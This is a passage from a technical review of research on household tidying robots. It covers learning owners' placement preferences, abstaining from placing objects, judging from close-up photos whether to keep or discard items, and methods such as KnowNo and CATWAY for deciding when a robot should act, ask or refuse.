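Multiplying these rates gives 85.0%, so all the failures came from seeing and handling objects. The summaries also made objects easier to classify, because the classifier only had to choose among a few categories such as "clothing" and "fruit". When it had to choose among all the object names in the scenario, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 70.7%.

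These conditions were easier than those in a home. The robot had the location of every container, and every object on the floor was meant to be put away, so it never had to decide whether to leave one alone.

### When several rules fit the examples

The clothes in the drawer and closet also fit the rule that dark shirts go in the closet and everything else goes in the drawer. Under that rule, black socks would go in the drawer. The model put them in the closet, but the examples don't establish which place is right.

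In *APRICOT*, the robot asks. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, studied putting groceries in a fridge after watching the owner do it twice. A language model proposes five rules that fit both demonstrations, and the program makes a plan for each. It then checks whether one plan would do well enough whichever rule is true. For each rule, it works out how much worse the plan would be than the best of the five plans, and averages the results:

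expected disadvantage = Σ P(rule) × (best score under the rule − this plan's score under the rule)

A score is the share of objects that end up in the place the rule specifies. If the five rules are equally likely, and a plan is perfect under four of them but 20 percentage points short under the fifth, its expected disadvantage is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. That is below the limit of 0.07, so the program acts without asking. When putting away clothes, it would ask about black socks only if there were some to put away.

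If no plan is good enough, the language model writes yes-or-no questions, and the program picks the one that should most reduce uncertainty about the rules. If five rules are equally likely and the owner's answers are reliable, a question that separates two rules from the other three provides about 0.97 bits of information, and one that separates one rule from the other four provides about 0.72. The program therefore picks questions that divide the rules more evenly.

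In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT found a rule equivalent to the true one 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A language model that only summarized the demonstrations found one 35% of the time. A model that decided what to ask and when to stop found one 39% of the time but asked far more questions, so choosing questions well mattered more than asking many.

Two questions is a light burden compared with the studies with real people, but APRICOT still ended up with the wrong rule in 42% of cases. One reason may be that it assumes the true rule is among its five candidates, so no answer can lead it to a rule outside them. The simulated owner was also a language model that answered from a written preference, while a real owner might say "it depends".

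Wang and colleagues also ran the planner on a physical robot in nine fridge scenarios. In the most crowded fridges, it found a collision-free spot for 96% of the objects, and 89% were placed according to the rule. For example, when a red pepper and a pineapple didn't both fit on the bottom shelf, it moved the pepper to the top shelf. These figures measure agreement with the rule the program had inferred, so they don't show whether an owner would have been happy with the fridge.

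### Real people are less consistent

The TidyBot and APRICOT tests both used invented owners who follow clear rules. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) presents PARSEC, a benchmark based on real people. The researchers hired people online to arrange household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. They used data from 72 people, each of whom arranged six sets of objects in the same piece of furniture. In a comparison of fridges, the real people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next than invented owners with TidyBot-style rules, and they differed more from each other.

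The robot sees five of a person's arrangements and has to complete the sixth, which may already contain some objects. Both the earlier arrangements and the objects already in place matter. One person put the peanut butter in several places over time, so the earlier arrangements alone don't show where it goes, but the robot can infer from the bread already on the bottom-left shelf that the sandwich things are there today.

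Ramachandruni and Chernova's own program, ContextSortLM, uses a language model to write rules for each past arrangement and then merge them into one list, which can give several acceptable places for the same object. The model then chooses among these places based on what is already on the shelves. The table shows how often each method matched the person's placement in a type of furniture it had not trained on.

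| Method | Past arrangements | Objects already in place | Correct placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Yes | No | 28% |
| ConSOR, a trained neural network | No | Yes | 31% |
| TidyBot | One, chosen at random | No | 44% |
| APRICOT without its questions | Yes | Yes | 53% |
| ContextSortLM | Yes | Yes | 59% |

TidyBot's score fell from 91% to 44% partly because the setup gave it only one past arrangement and didn't let it take into account the objects on the shelves. The test was also harder for collaborative filtering than the earlier robot trial, where 15 of the 17 objects were already in place. But even the best method, with all the available information, put about four in ten objects in a different place from where the owner had put them. The three best methods used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, so a current model might do better.

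A placement can differ from the owner's own choice and still be acceptable. Ramachandruni and Chernova had 108 people study a stranger's past arrangements and judge the results of four methods. The judges said ContextSortLM's arrangement matched the owner's preferences perfectly in 38% to 61% of cases, depending on the type of furniture. Their rankings of the methods showed few clear differences, which suggests that they accepted a fair amount of variation. They were less forgiving when an irrelevant object took up a place with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. The owners didn't judge the results, and they may be stricter than strangers because they have to find their things every day.

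ContextSortLM is also easily misled by objects left in the wrong place by accident. It may treat the fridge as an acceptable place for mugs if someone once left one there.

### "Unplaced" as an answer

All of these methods assign a place to every object they receive, even if none of the available places is right. A robot can instead postpone the hard cases. *Autonomous Planning Based on Spatial Concepts to Tidy Up Home Environments* (Taniguchi, Isobe and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that first observes a tidy home and learns which objects belong in which areas. When it later tidies, it starts with the objects whose places are clearest and leaves unknown ones until the end, when it asks the user about them. If someone interrupts the robot halfway through, it will have done mostly the safe part of the job.

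*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) instead treats "unplaced" as one of the possible answers. In the paper, abstention means that the object doesn't belong in this person's arrangement of the room, so leaving it out is correct. This differs from holding back because of doubt, since a robot could be certain that an object should stay unplaced.

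No existing dataset tested this, so Collin and Ayub made one, called APOR. They wrote ten profiles of how people organize things. A "Cluttercore" owner likes dense displays, a "Low Reach" owner needs everything at a low or middle height, and an "Exclusionist" owner is selective about what belongs in a room. The language model Gemma simulated three users for each profile, 30 in total. Each user had a kitchen, bathroom, living room, bedroom and office, and arranged up to 20 objects in each room six times, for 900 arrangements in all. About half of the objects on offer suited the room, and the rest came from the full catalog of 581.

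Gemma left many objects unplaced, and the number varied greatly by profile. The researchers therefore kept a random 40% of these objects and removed the rest, which lowered the overall unplaced share to 17%.

Their robot software, APOLLO, has two parts. The first is a small model that trains from scratch on five of one user's past arrangements of one room and runs on an ordinary computer. It represents each object and each surface as a list of 32 numbers, and "unplaced" counts as a surface. The score for putting object x on surface s is

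score(x, s) = E(x) · v(s) + b(s)

E(x) is the object's list, and b(s) is how much this user favors the surface in general. The list v(s) combines what the model has learned about the surface, the average of the objects on it now, and a summary of the whole room. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The second part is a language model that works like ContextSortLM. APOLLO uses it only when the small model's two best options are nearly tied:

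margin = highest probability − second-highest probability

On APOR, the threshold is 0.05. If the small model gives a mug 0.41 for the shelf, 0.38 for the desk and 0.21 for "unplaced", the margin between the top two options is only 0.03, so the language model decides. If it gives 0.70 for "unplaced" and 0.20 for the drawer, the robot leaves the mug out. Using the language model mainly when the small model is unsure saves time and can keep details of the home private.

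But the rule can let the small model decide even when the model's top choice is probably wrong. For example, probabilities of 0.30, 0.24 and many smaller ones give a margin of 0.06, which is enough under the rule, but the top choice has only an estimated 30% chance of being right. The rule also ignores how much harm a mistake would do, so it treats a wobbly vase and a spoon alike.

On PARSEC, where "unplaced" is never the right answer, APOLLO placed 61% of objects correctly, compared with 59% for ContextSortLM. APOLLO sent 23% of objects to the language model on PARSEC and 57% on APOR. The table gives the APOR results, averaged over scenes and profiles.

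| Method | Right surface, for objects that belong in the room | Correctly left unplaced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| Small model alone | 17% | 56% | 38% |
| APOLLO | 25% | 47% | 39% |

The language model put away nearly four out of five objects that should have stayed out, even though it could label an object "unplaced". The small model was much better at leaving things out but worse at finding the right surface. APOLLO fell between them on both tasks and scored only slightly higher than either overall. It still put away more than half of the objects its user would have left out, and in the most complex rooms it correctly left out only 38% of them.

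Some of these scores reflect how often "unplaced" was the right answer. For Exclusionist users, a robot that left everything unplaced would have been right for 72% of the objects it had to decide about, while the small model scored 77%. Averaged over the ten profiles, "unplaced" was right about 30% of the time, which is more than the language model's overall score. This comparison is rough because the scores in the table give every scene equal weight, but doing nothing would have been a useful baseline to test.

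The overall score also weights all errors equally, although a book left out is much easier to find than one in the wrong drawer.

Collin and Ayub also tested the effect of existing mistakes by putting one of five objects, or two of ten, on the wrong surface before the robot began.

| Method | Five in place, none wrong | Five in place, one wrong | Ten in place, none wrong | Ten in place, two wrong |
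|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 25.1% | 25.4% | 24.3% | 22.9% |
| Small model alone | 29.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 36.9% |
| APOLLO | 32.7% | 32.4% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

The effect was small, and it was largest for the language model when two of ten objects were in the wrong place. This is encouraging for a robot that must learn in an imperfect home. However, the test measured only whether the errors misled the robot about other objects, not whether it noticed a misplaced object or moved it back. A room that needs tidying may also have far more than a fifth of its contents in the wrong place.

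### Put away or thrown away

APOR can show that a method may be good at placing objects but poor at leaving them alone, or the reverse. It can't show how often real people would want an object left alone, because a language model wrote the preferences, no person checked them, and the researchers partly set the share of unplaced objects. PARSEC's preferences come from real people, who could leave out objects they considered irrelevant, but the benchmark scores only the objects they placed, so it doesn't test whether a method can leave objects alone.

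The "unplaced" label also covers situations that call for different actions. A saucepan in the bedroom should go to the kitchen, a sweet wrapper should go in the bin, and a library book by the door may be there to remind its owner to return it. In APOR, "unplaced" could be the correct label for all three, so a robot that learned from it would still need another way to decide what to do with each.

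These datasets seldom include decisions about whether to throw something away, and when a bin appears, it is just another place to put things. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user puts a soda can and a Pepsi can in the recycling bin, and the language model correctly summarizes this as "cans in the recycling bin", but this rule doesn't distinguish empty cans from full ones. A robot that applied it to the desk would recycle the unopened drink, and a benchmark that scored the robot on following the user's examples would count that as correct.

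## Judging from photographs what to keep, clean or discard

A close-up photograph can show whether a drink can is empty or sealed, which is enough for most people to decide what to do with it. The banana, can and Lego car on the example desk come from Kwon and colleagues, who tested how well a robot can tidy using photographs and general knowledge but no information about the owner.

### The MessySurfaces test

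Their dataset, MessySurfaces, covers 308 objects on 70 real surfaces. Forty-five of the surfaces are office desks, and the rest are kitchen counters, bathroom counters and household tables. The researchers recruited 51 people, who each picked four to six objects on a cluttered surface, photographed the whole scene, and took five close-ups of each object (top, front, back, left and right).

Each object has a multiple-choice question. To write the options, a language model listed five states the object could be in and then an action for each one. These are the options for a cup:

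| State | Action |
|---|---|
| Clean and empty | Leave it |
| Filled with a drink | Put it on a coaster |
| Empty, with dried residue | Clean and dry it |
| Full of pens | Organize the pens |
| Chipped or cracked | Throw it away |

Five annotators looked at the photographs and chose the best option. The most popular answer counted as correct, or both answers if two tied. The researchers dropped 16 questions because most annotators thought none of the options fit.

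Because the test pairs each state with an action, it mostly measures whether a robot can recognize the state. A real owner might want to keep a chipped cup that a child made at school, but no option allows for that.

### How the robot looks closer

The program begins with a photograph of the scene and a correct list of the objects in it. It then repeats these steps up to five times:

1. A language model, GPT-4, reasons about how to treat each object and writes a yes-or-no question that would affect the decision. For example, an apple belongs in the bin if someone has bitten into it, so the question is "Is the apple partially eaten?"
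2. GPT-4 chooses the most useful of the five camera angles, such as the top view for a mug with opaque sides.
3. The robot takes the close-up. In the dataset test, the program simply retrieves the matching photograph.
4. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, answers the question with yes, no or unknown, and the program adds the answer to its notes.

At the end, GPT-4 reads the notes and picks one of the five options.

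The researchers told GPT-4 to ask only questions that a photograph could answer, and not to ask whether an object was in use. The robot can therefore find out that a banana is half eaten and turning brown, but not whether its owner plans to finish it.

### What the close-ups added

Kwon and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler ones. The gains below are averages over two versions of the test, one in which InstructBLIP answered the questions and one in which people did.

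| Simpler method | Gain from the full method | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| No questions, only the list of objects | 27.7 points | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Questions answered from the scene photograph alone | About 6 points | No (p > 0.05) |
| Factual questions unrelated to tidying, such as a cup's color | About 5 points | No (p > 0.05) |

The paper's headline improvement of 12.9% is the average of these three gains, so most of it comes from the comparison with asking nothing. The test provides good evidence that a robot should find out an object's state before deciding what to do with it, but much less evidence that it has to move its camera to do so.

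Annotators said the scene photograph didn't show enough to answer the question for 68% of objects on average. They found 35.5% more questions answerable from the angles GPT-4 chose, and 31% more from the front view. These better pictures helped InstructBLIP only a little. The stronger of its two versions answered 52.0% of questions correctly from the scene, 56.3% from the chosen angle and 56.7% from the front, so a robot that always photographed objects from the front would have done about as well as one that used GPT-4's angles.

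The questions also became less useful with each round. For a toy train set, GPT-4's first question was whether the pieces formed a layout, which matters if a child is still playing with it, but by the fourth round its questions were about batteries.

Kwon and colleagues also ran the method on a robot arm with a camera on its wrist, using 11 objects on two surfaces. One was a child's play table with toys that included a train set and the Lego car. The other held kitchen waste to recycle, send to landfill or leave in place. The full method beat the version without close-ups by 18 points and the other two by 13.5 points each. With 11 objects, 18 points is a difference of two objects. The researchers chose objects whose correct treatment was obvious and entered their positions by hand. The trial therefore shows that the method can run on a real arm, but not how it would handle a doubtful case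 like the receipt.

### Look again or ask

Despite the camera's weak results, looking has an advantage over asking because it doesn't interrupt the owner. In Liu and Yang's *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), a vision-language model decides at each step whether the robot should take another view, ask the user or select an object. It should look if the missing fact is visible somewhere in the room, and ask if it needs to know what the user wants.

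Liu and Yang compared this robot with one that selected an object immediately and two that asked questions without moving the camera. They tested each of the four robots once in each of nine tabletop scenarios, for 36 trials. In five scenarios, the requested object was in view but the deciding detail was unclear. The new robot chose correctly in all five, in three of them by finding a hidden surface or reading small print. The two robots that asked questions also succeeded, but they needed the person's help in those three scenarios. The robot that selected immediately chose correctly in two of the five.

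In two other scenarios, the user hadn't said which medicine they wanted, and moving a camera couldn't show which. The new robot read the packages and then asked about the medicines by name, while the fixed-camera robots had to describe what the packages looked like. In the last two, the requested object was out of view, and only the robot that moved its camera found it. One run per scenario is too few to estimate a success rate, and the robots were asked to pick out an object rather than tidy.

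To decide whether to keep the receipt, the robot needs to look at it and ask the user about it. If a close-up shows that it is for a kettle bought last week, the robot can ask "Are you returning the kettle?" Users can answer that correctly without looking up from what they are doing much more easily than they can answer "Do you need this paper?"

A robot also needs a rule for when to stop looking. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), a robot accepts a fact, such as "the cup is on the table", only if a vision-language model gives consistent answers and confirms that the view is good enough. Otherwise it tries another viewpoint, up to a fixed limit. If a tidying robot reaches that limit and is still unsure whether something is rubbish, it should leave the object or ask.

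### When people disagree about the same cup

The MessySurfaces annotators agreed only 67% of the time, and people who could see every photograph didn't always match the majority answer. To find out why, Kwon and colleagues took nine questions to which a person and the program had given the same wrong answer, and asked a participant whether a missing preference could explain the mistake. The participant said yes for eight. The researchers used one of these to adjust their prompt and added the stated preference to the other seven. GPT-4 then answered six of the seven correctly, so it could apply a preference once it was given one. But the participant supplied each preference to explain an answer already marked as correct, so the result probably exaggerates how much an owner's general preferences would help.

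Some of the disagreement was about dust. Most people wanted to leave a slightly dusty game controller alone but clean a slightly dusty keyboard. Different people labeled different surfaces, so a robot trained on these answers would learn from many owners with different standards.

Majority answers are an especially weak basis for throwing things away. If three of five annotators would throw out a cracked cup, the best estimate is that about 60% of owners would agree, but the robot needed to be at least 98% sure in the earlier receipt calculations. Even a unanimous vote of five isn't enough, because if one owner in ten would object, five random annotators would still all vote to discard the cup 59% of the time. The robot would need about 300 unanimous votes to be 95% confident that no more than one owner in a hundred would object.

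The scoring does not reflect this problem, because it counts a wrongly discarded object the same as one wrongly left in place. Suppose two robots each make ten mistakes on 100 objects. The first leaves ten pieces of rubbish, and the second throws out ten things the owner wanted. Both score 90%. With the earlier penalties of 5 for leaving rubbish and 100 for discarding something wanted, the first robot's penalties total 50 and the second's total 1,000.

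### Newer models on parts of the problem

GPT-4 and InstructBLIP date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies have tested newer models on parts of the same judgement.

Part of this judgment is recognizing an object's state. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tests models on 404 pairs of video frames that differ in the state of one object, such as a closed and an open cabinet. A model has to match each picture to a description, match each description to a picture, and identify what changed. GPT-4o, the best of eight models, averaged 65.7% on the separate tasks, where guessing gives 50%. It got every task right for only 10.9% of pairs, and for 3.2% when the difference was slight. Across the models, most errors came from giving the same answer for both pictures. Such a model might answer "yes" to "Is the mug empty?" whatever the mug contains.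 A robot could guard against this by also asking "Is there anything in the mug?" and leaving the mug alone if the answers contradict each other.

The robot also has to choose the right bin. Park, Kumar and Rajpurkar (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Intelligence in Recyclability*, tested three models from 2024 on photographs of 100 commonly discarded items. With Boston's recycling rules in the prompt, GPT-4o was right for 94% of them. It did worse on dirty items. When shown the same item clean and soiled, it classified both correctly only 60% of the time, and the models tended to reject dirty items that were still recyclable. The researchers had trouble establishing the right answers themselves, even after calling and visiting city recycling managers. They also acknowledge that their scoring treats wrongly recycling an item the same as wrongly rejecting it, although wrongly recycling is worse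 because it contaminates the batch. Every item in the test is already rubbish, so it doesn't measure whether a model can decide what to throw away, which is the decision that most concerns an owner.

More recent models still have trouble with problems that require looking at an image repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses problems of this kind. People solved nearly all of them in about half a minute each, while leading models failed most of them. The best AI agent, with code and other tools, solved half. Checking thirty objects on a crowded desk also requires going back to the image many times, though the exam's problems aren't about tidying.

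A robot that sees accurately could still misjudge some cases. *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of social norms based on first-person videos, found that vision-language models were worse than people at judging appropriate behavior, partly because they prioritized the wrong norm.

### When values conflict

RobotValues, the dataset with the woman looking through her mementos, is about this kind of priority. Han and colleagues created it almost entirely with AI models:

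1. They took personal details, such as age, household size and occupation, from real respondents to the World Values Survey in 64 countries, and added a room and a time of day.
2. Language models turned these details into household scenes and wrote 17 possible robot actions for each, based on values such as privacy, safety and efficiency.
3. Language models wrote how each affected person would react to each action, and used these reactions to label the value that the action put first.
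4. An image model drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

Another model filtered the results at each stage, and one researcher checked the remaining images by hand. Just over half of the 16,000 planned scenes passed, with about seven actions each.

Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models that robotics researchers use, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Cosmos-Reason2. When the models chose freely, their choices favored safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy and protecting sensitive information. This is a concern for a robot that takes close-ups of papers on a desk, because a photograph taken to identify a receipt could also record a medical letter.

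The models were also hard to redirect. They were right about 20% of the time when a requested value conflicted with their usual choice, which is about the same as choosing at random, and 65% to 80% of the time when it matched. Even when a model could correctly identify which value an action served, its accuracy in conflicting cases stayed below 30%.

Training a small Qwen3-VL model on part of the dataset raised its accuracy in conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. These scores measure agreement with labels written by language models. Han and colleagues did not test general-purpose commercial models such as ChatGPT, so the strongest current models may be easier to redirect than those tested.

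### Scoring how tidy a table looks

A robot that judges objects one at a time still has to decide when the whole surface is tidy enough. Some researchers have trained neural networks to score tidiness from a picture. In a survey for *Tidy Up the Table* (Xu and Hsu, 2023), more than 90% of people put grouping similar objects first and visual neatness second. Xu and Hsu therefore used a language model to choose the groups and a learned score to choose the exact positions. They trained the score on picture sequences made by starting with tidy tables and moving random objects one at a time, counting earlier pictures in each sequence as tidier than later ones. On 70 simulated tables, 30 people judged the results tidy in both respects more than 90% of the time on average, compared with at most 32% for a language model alone.

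Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, used the same idea to score tidiness. They started with tidy tables, scattered the objects on them in four steps, and scored the five resulting pictures 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. They then trained a network on 162,000 such scenes to score new ones. When 17 people looked at tables as they were being tidied, they began to call them tidy at an average score of 0.85, ranging from 0.82 for coffee tables to 0.90 for dining tables. A robot could use such a score to decide when to stop tidying, but people's ratings varied more as the scenes got tidier, so they disagreed most around that stopping point.

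On a physical robot, the method scored above 0.85 in 17 of 20 trials. The same score guided the robot and measured its success, so this is weaker evidence than asking people. In a separate simulated test, people still moved objects a total of 57 cm on average before they were satisfied with a table the method had arranged, compared with 65 cm and 88 cm for two earlier methods.

A tidiness score can help a robot choose where to put things it is already allowed to move, but not what to keep, because every picture in a training sequence shows the same objects in different positions. A half-finished jigsaw would probably score badly, and the network was never trained to lower the score when a receipt disappears.

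## Deciding whether to ask: tests on written instructions

The receipt calculation gives a rule for when to ask, but the rule needs a probability that matches how often the robot is right. Language models don't reliably produce such a probability, and they can write a wrong plan as fluently as a right one. Several research groups have looked for reliable ways to decide from a model's answers whether to act or ask. They have tested their methods mainly on written instructions, which let them try hundreds of cases without a robot.

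### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced the best-known method, KnowNo. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, then writes four possible next actions, labeled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
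3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The letters matter because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, so the same plan would look less likely if it were written in more words.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labeled examples to decide how many options to keep. People mark the correct option in N example scenarios, and the program computes 1 minus the score of the correct option in each one. Call this number κ. Then

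q = the k-th smallest κ, where k is (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

keep an option if its score is at least 1 − q

Here ε is the failure rate the user will accept. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, k is 341. If the 341st smallest κ is 0.8, the correct option scored at least 0.2 in 341 of the examples, and 0.2 becomes the threshold.

Suppose the owner says "put the car away" when both the Lego car and a toy police car are on the desk. The scores below are illustrative.

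| Option | Score | Survives? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Put the Lego car on the shelf | 0.48 | Yes |
| B. Put the police car on the shelf | 0.37 | Yes |
| C. Put both cars on the shelf | 0.09 | No |
| D. Put the Lego car in a drawer | 0.04 | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.02 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which car the owner means. If the owner had said "put the Lego car on the shelf", option A might have scored 0.95 and been the only one left, and the robot would have acted without asking.

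The method guarantees that the correct option is kept with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples. The scenario's κ is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or just over 85%, of falling within the limit. When the correct option is kept, the robot either carries it out or learns from the person which one it is. This guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the researchers might have collected. Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold so that, with 99% probability, the target also holds for the set they did collect.

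A job with five independent steps, each with an 85% success rate, would succeed only 44% of the time. To make the 85% rate apply to the whole job, KnowNo gives each example job the lowest score that a correct option received at any step, and sets the threshold from those scores.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The robot knew only some of these preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

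### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the choice of action, not the movement that follows. In an office kitchen with bins for recycling, compost and landfill, KnowNo made an acceptable choice in 87% of cases, above its target of 85%, but the robot finished only 76% of the tasks. The proof also assumes that the list of objects is right and that the person answers correctly.

New instructions have to resemble the examples too. The guarantee for a threshold set on 400 kitchen scenarios doesn't extend to a desk full of papers. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect examples from its own user at home. Labeling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for longer jobs, which is a lot to ask of a robot's owner.

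The guarantee also does not limit the number of questions, so a robot that asked about everything would meet any target. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options labeled D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still met its target, but it asked in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

For tidying, the most serious gap is that every mistake counts the same. Suppose "throw the receipt away" scores 0.9 and "keep it" scores 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, only the first option survives, so the robot throws the receipt away without asking. Even if the 0.9 is accurate, it is far below the 98% or more that the earlier penalties required. The robot could meet its 85% target while making most of its mistakes on the objects that matter most.

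Sun and colleagues observed that KnowNo also does not account for vagueness. One of its simulated tests used instructions such as moving "a few blocks" and counted only one number of blocks as correct, though someone who says "a few" may not have a specific number in mind.

### Needless questions as an error

A robot's overall rate of asking doesn't show whether it asks at the right times. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, therefore measured two errors separately. The over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot is unsure. The over-step rate is the share of cases in which the robot is wrong, among those in which it is sure. They also checked whether the options the robot kept were exactly the valid ones, because a robot told to "bring me a soda" asks a bad question if it offers Coke, Sprite or an apple.

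The method gives the model worked examples of reasoning before it decides. For each of 400 training tasks, a person supplies the valid options and the model explains why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program shows the model the explanations from the three most similar tasks. The model then reasons about the new instruction in the same way, and can either name the valid options directly or pass its scores through conformal prediction, as KnowNo does.

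The table shows results with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 tasks that included safety problems, such as choosing a bowl for the microwave. The target for the conformal methods was 85%.

| Method | Correct option included | Asked | Over-ask rate | Over-step rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

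KnowNo was unsure in half of the tasks that needed no question. The explanations removed nearly all of these needless questions, but they reduced confident mistakes less than the over-step rates suggest. KnowNo was sure in 22.5% of the tasks and wrong in 35.3% of those, so it made confident mistakes in about 8% of all tasks. The introspective version with conformal prediction was sure more often and wrong less often when sure, so it also made confident mistakes in about 8% of all tasks.

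The direct version did best on every measure in the table but has no guarantee. Its examples came from tasks much like the test tasks, so its lead might shrink in an unfamiliar home. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't tell one kind of uncertainty from another, so a robot using it might ask the owner what is in the mug when it could simply look.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

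An instruction can be ambiguous on paper and still need no question. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, built a dataset around this point. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each pair with a clear version and an ambiguous one, plus a list of the objects in the kitchen. Language models wrote the instructions, and three people on the team reviewed them. The ambiguous versions fall into three types:

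| Type | Share of pairs | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 42% | "Pour it into a mug", with a glass mug and a ceramic one | Ask |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Toast bread, without naming the toaster | Work it out |
| Safety | 15.5% | Heat chicken wings on a plate, when only some plates are safe in a microwave | Work it out, though an obvious question is more forgivable |

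The reasoning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs. A robot shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, because almost everyone wants them washed, and a person who doesn't would probably say so.

Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and several other methods with four language models. One of these methods, LofreeCP, also uses conformal prediction but estimates uncertainty from repeated answers instead of the model's internal probabilities. The table shows how often the robot asked.

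| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

None of these robots asked more often when a question was needed than when it wasn't. A simpler method, in which the model labels its own answer "certain" or "uncertain", never produced a question with any model. The researchers think the GPT models gave their top option such a high score that no other option remained under consideration.

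KnowNo did much better when the same team ran it on its original tasks, with a success rate of 79%, though it asked in at least 80% of cases. Those scenes contain three or four objects, while an AmbiK kitchen averages about 23, which is closer to a real desk or worktop. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do. Comparing types is still useful because it can expose a robot that asks at random.

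### When the answer is in the conversation

Sometimes the owner has already answered the question the robot would ask. In an example from *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025), a person talks about making a baked potato and then says "put a heated one in the sink". Someone following the conversation would know that "one" means the potato, but the robot's planner chose a plate. The paper calls such references vague, but this report calls them ambiguous because the difficulty is in telling which object the person means.

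The benchmark has 2,700 instructions at nine levels of difficulty, which combine three levels of wording with three types of conversation. The wording ranges from naming the object every time to naming it only once, early in the conversation. The conversation can be complete, contain a misleading name (a Mrs. Rose in a room with a rose), or also lack some of the relevant words. The robot carries out each task in the AI2-THOR simulator.

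One planner, built on the small model Llama 3.1-8B, completed 57.7% of the tasks when it received only a plainly worded instruction. Adding the conversation reduced this to 46.9%, even though every object was still named. Success fell to 30.1% when the final instruction used indirect references, and to 22.1% when most of the conversation did too. The main cause was that the planner lost track of the object. Such failures rose from 22.6% to 53.9% of tasks, while failures in planning the actions became somewhat less common.

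The most effective remedy was having the model rewrite the instruction in plain terms before planning, which raised the planner's success rate by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Dropping the conversation cut success on the indirect instructions by more than half, from 30.1% to 13.1% at the easier level and from 22.1% to 9.4% at the harder one.

Jiang and colleagues scored completed tasks, not questions, so their test can't show how often a robot should ask. It does suggest that before asking what "it" means, a robot should take the easy step of using what it has just heard, such as the owner talking about the Lego car. The researchers tested only small models because they wanted ones that could run on the robot itself, and a larger model might need less help.

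### CATWAY: putting a price on each mistake

KnowNo chooses between acting and asking, and gives every error the same weight. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds refusal as a third action and sets a separate penalty for each kind of error. An instruction can be in one of four conditions:

- Clear: the robot can do it, may do it, and has only one reasonable way to read it.
- Ambiguous: it has several reasonable readings that lead to different actions.
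- Infeasible: the robot lacks an object, place or ability it needs.
- Unsafe: it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no authority to give it.

The penalties form a loss matrix:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot uses the same rule as in the receipt calculation, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. Write c, a, i and u for the probabilities of the four conditions. The expected losses are

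execute: 5a + 3i + 20u

ask: c + i + 2u

refuse: 4c + 3a

Comparing them gives a simple test. The robot executes if c > 5a + 2i + 18u, refuses if 4i + 5u > 3, and otherwise asks.

Suppose an instruction has a 0.90 probability of being clear, 0.08 of being ambiguous, 0.01 of being infeasible, and 0.01 of being unsafe. The right-hand side of the first condition is 0.40 + 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.60, which is less than 0.90, so the robot acts. If three percentage points shift from clear to unsafe, making those probabilities 0.87 and 0.04, the right-hand side rises to 1.14 and the robot asks.

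An operator who thinks an unsafe action deserves a penalty of 100 can change that one number, which turns the 18 into 98. The robot then asks more often but doesn't refuse more often, and it needs no retraining.

### From eleven answers to one probability

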